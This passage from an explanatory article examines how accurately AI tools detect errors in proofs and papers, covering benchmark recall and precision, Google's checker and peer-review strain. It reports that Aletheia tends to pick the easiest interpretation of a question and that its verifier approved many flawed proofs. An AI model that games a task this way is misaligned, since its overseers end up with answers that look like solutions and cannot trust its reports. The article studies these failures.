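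Their 89.7% recall, or 26 errors out of 29, is the highest in the table and comes from the system closest to the one that reviewed the SNARG preprint. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 96%. The errors had also been public for some time, so Gemini's training data may have included some of the retraction notices. Google's developers ran the test and did not report precision. Still, a single call to the same underlying model found only 16 of the 29 errors, so the tool's added steps made a large difference. The tool divides a paper into segments, spends more computing power on the harder ones, and has separate agents examine each segment with the whole paper as context. In one case, the single call accepted a false claim about maps between operator spaces, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

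### How many of the alarms are right

The lowest and highest precision figures, 6.1% and 83.2%, measure different things. Son and colleagues counted every alarm as false unless it matched an error already on their list. They thought it highly unlikely that the models had found real errors missing from the list. Bianchi and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Their checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per published AI paper, and most of the alarms they examined were correct. If papers in other fields are similar, some of the "false" alarms on SPOT probably pointed to real but smaller mistakes.

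Most of the confirmed mistakes behind the 83.2% figure were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a typo in a formula. Bianchi and colleagues, who checked the alarms themselves, judged 86 to be potentially substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result or mislead a reader. Thus 27% of the 316 alarms led to a mistake of that kind, in a sample of papers that the checker had already marked as containing at least one. For someone looking for a fatal flaw in a proof, the figure is likely to be closer to 27% than to 83%.

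The 16 AI-written proofs provide perhaps the fairest measurement of both detection and false alarms, because the referees had recorded what was wrong as well as where. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Barkallah and colleagues found about two thirds of the errors in one run, and roughly a quarter of the reported errors were false alarms. Each proof attempted a single problem, and a model has many more chances to make mistakes when checking a long paper. On the 100 mathematics papers, for which they used a smaller model, about 40% of the errors remained undetected even after eight runs.

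Mohnblatt asked about the false-positive rate, strictly the share of sound papers that a system wrongly reports as flawed. Few tests include enough sound work to measure it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a very small one that does, with 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. Three standard checkers repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid ones over pedantic points. A new checker caught all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones.

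One of the checker's rejections shows how hard it can be to define a false alarm. The checker rejected a proof that divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, because the stated condition on the matrix allowed those entries to be zero. A human expert had accepted the proof because the matrices used in this area always have positive diagonals. The objection was correct for the condition as written but did not apply to the matrices the author had in mind.

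In October 2026, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* still described the precision of AI checkers on published papers as low. Its proposed method sets an explicit limit on false rejections and rejects a proof only if an independent check confirms a suspected error. Google used a prompt with a similar aim on the SNARG preprint, but asked the model to criticize its own findings.

### Repeated runs and different models

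A user who wants to miss fewer errors can run a checker several times and collect everything it reports. Each extra run can only add to the list, so recall tends to rise and precision tends to fall. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run produces ten possible issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs would then leave the user with about 100 issues to read for one critical error.

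Combining models raises recall further, because they miss different errors. Nguyen and colleagues' best configuration found 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together found 83.3%. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. But the best system made 512 comments on ten papers to find its 71 errors. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, and some may have identified real problems in the original papers.

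All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. Models seem to be worse at noticing an omission than at comparing two statements in the text.

The gap in the SNARG preprint was of the easier kind in this respect, although the two conflicting passages were in different places. Nguyen and colleagues tested OpenAIReview, a system from a University of Chicago lab that deals with this difficulty directly. It reads a paper passage by passage, keeps a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims, and checks each new passage against that summary. It caught 68.4% of the faulty reasoning, compared with 36.8% for a single prompt.

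Barkallah and colleagues use a different technique for similar errors, in which their system rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks them separately. In one olympiad solution, an early proposition showed that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used the proposition as if it had shown that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition but not the stronger claim. The SNARG proof contains the same type of mistake, because it relies on perfect consistency after establishing only statistical consistency.

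### What happened when Aletheia checked its own proofs

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database of Paul Erdős's questions listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 answers came back as potentially correct. These were the answers that had passed Aletheia's own verifier. Mathematicians then graded them and could reach a definite verdict on 200:

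| Verdict | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the proofs the verifier approved were wrong. The 50 answers in the middle row were mathematically valid, but many were trivial because they relied on careless wording or an ambiguous term. In their paper on Aletheia itself, Feng and colleagues write that the model tends to choose whichever interpretation of a question is easiest to answer. They conclude that it remains much more error-prone than humans "even with its verifier mechanism".

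The 68.5% figure doesn't measure how often the verifier misses errors, because the mathematicians graded only the answers it approved. Nobody knows how many wrong proofs it correctly rejected. Most attempts at open problems fail, so even a verifier that rejects nine out of ten wrong proofs can approve more wrong proofs than right ones. Aletheia's repeated attempts also give it many chances to produce a mistake that the verifier can't detect, whereas a human author who has never used the verifier doesn't select for such mistakes. Finally, the run used a weaker base model than the one Google had by January 2026.

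The result does show that a model's approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Barkallah and colleagues cite a study by Luong and others that supports this, in which Gemini Deep Think was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs despite its gold-medal performance at solving the problems. A reported error is easier to check because it directs the reader to a passage, as it did for Jain and Jin, while checking an approval means checking the whole proof.

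*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains why Aletheia's 13 out of 700 on the Erdős problems is not a success rate, though people have also quoted the figures as a measure of how well it solves problems. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and the database's "open" label did not mean that an expert had confirmed a problem's status. Feng and colleagues first counted five new solutions, but in the paper on Aletheia they reclassified one as a rediscovery, leaving four.

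The grading took a lot of human work. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas quickly narrowed the 212 answers to 27, which specialists then examined. Finding out whether a solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question took the longest, and a better proof checker would not have removed that work.

### Other reported finds

Reports of individual successes have continued. In February 2026, Google reported that Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, had used Gemini 3 Deep Think to review a technical mathematics paper related to physics, and that the model found a logical flaw human peer reviewers had missed. The SNARG case is not evidence that human reviewers missed an error. In August 2026, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik reported a flaw, found with AI assistance, in a published encryption scheme. Neither these reports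 nor the SNARG case establishes how often the same systems fail.

None of the benchmarks above measures the ability to attack a cryptographic scheme, which is a different task from finding an error in its security proof. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures.

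### Failure modes and the strain on peer review

Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that their models hallucinate and make mistakes such as a wrong constant or an invalid assumption. They advise researchers to point out each mistake specifically, after which the model often produces a correct argument. This requires the researcher to recognize the mistake. A more troublesome failure for reviewing is that the tool marks a correct proof as wrong because it misinterprets the argument, which Jayaram and colleagues list among the most frequent complaints in their trials. Google's developers say they have dealt with two other common complaints, outdated knowledge and misread PDF files, but they are still working on this one, which they regard as a product of any system based on language models.

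Woodruff and colleagues warn of "an impending crisis in peer review" in the conclusion of their collection. Jayaram and colleagues, including Woodruff, explain the argument in more detail in their paper about Google's tool. Checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days, and AI makes papers much faster to produce. Submissions to three leading AI conferences rose from about 17,000 in 2020 to 45,000 in 2025, and the estimate for 2026 is nearly 74,000. Jayaram and colleagues can't say how much of this growth AI caused, but they conclude that human reviewers will not keep up and that AI will have to do part of the reviewing.

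They describe four roles that AI could take: helping authors before submission, helping reviewers, writing a separate review for a human to weigh, or eventually running the whole process. Google's tool took the first role in its conference trials. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that went further, in which the AAAI-26 conference supplied a clearly labelled AI review for every submission to its main track.

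Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that if authors use AI to remove obvious mistakes, weak papers will look stronger and reviewers may have to work harder to recognize them. They also warn that a reviewer who relies on an AI report may end up checking the report instead of the paper. But human review is itself unreliable. When NeurIPS sent a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. Choosing papers at random would have produced disagreement on about 35%.

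They suggest that a preprint server could run an AI check on every new submission, and point out that a single call to Gemini would have caught more than half of the errors in their test. But every paper in that test was known to contain an error, and most new preprints presumably have no fatal one. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 preprints do. A checker that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers would also raise 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its warnings would be correct. The proposal therefore depends on the false-positive rate, which Google has not published.

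Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Woodruff and colleagues' warning, but Feng and colleagues address the same problem in their report on the Erdős problems. They object that people who say AI is accelerating science usually leave out the time experts spend checking wrong output, correcting subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. By that standard, an AI reviewer saves time only if the errors it finds save experts more time than they lose to its false alarms.

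Nguyen and colleagues also accept that AI has to help, but for a different reason. They cite Liu and Tan's model of a "review death spiral", in which overloaded reviewers make more random decisions, which encourages people to submit weak papers, which overloads reviewers further. According to the model, only a better ability to tell strong papers from weak ones can stop the spiral. Nguyen and colleagues found some of this ability in existing systems. When they paired highly regarded papers with poorly regarded ones, the best system made more comments on the poorly regarded paper in 83% of pairs. Because they judged quality by citations, review scores and acceptance decisions, this result shows agreement with human opinion, not that the comments were correct. When they opened the system to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false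 positives and nitpicks.
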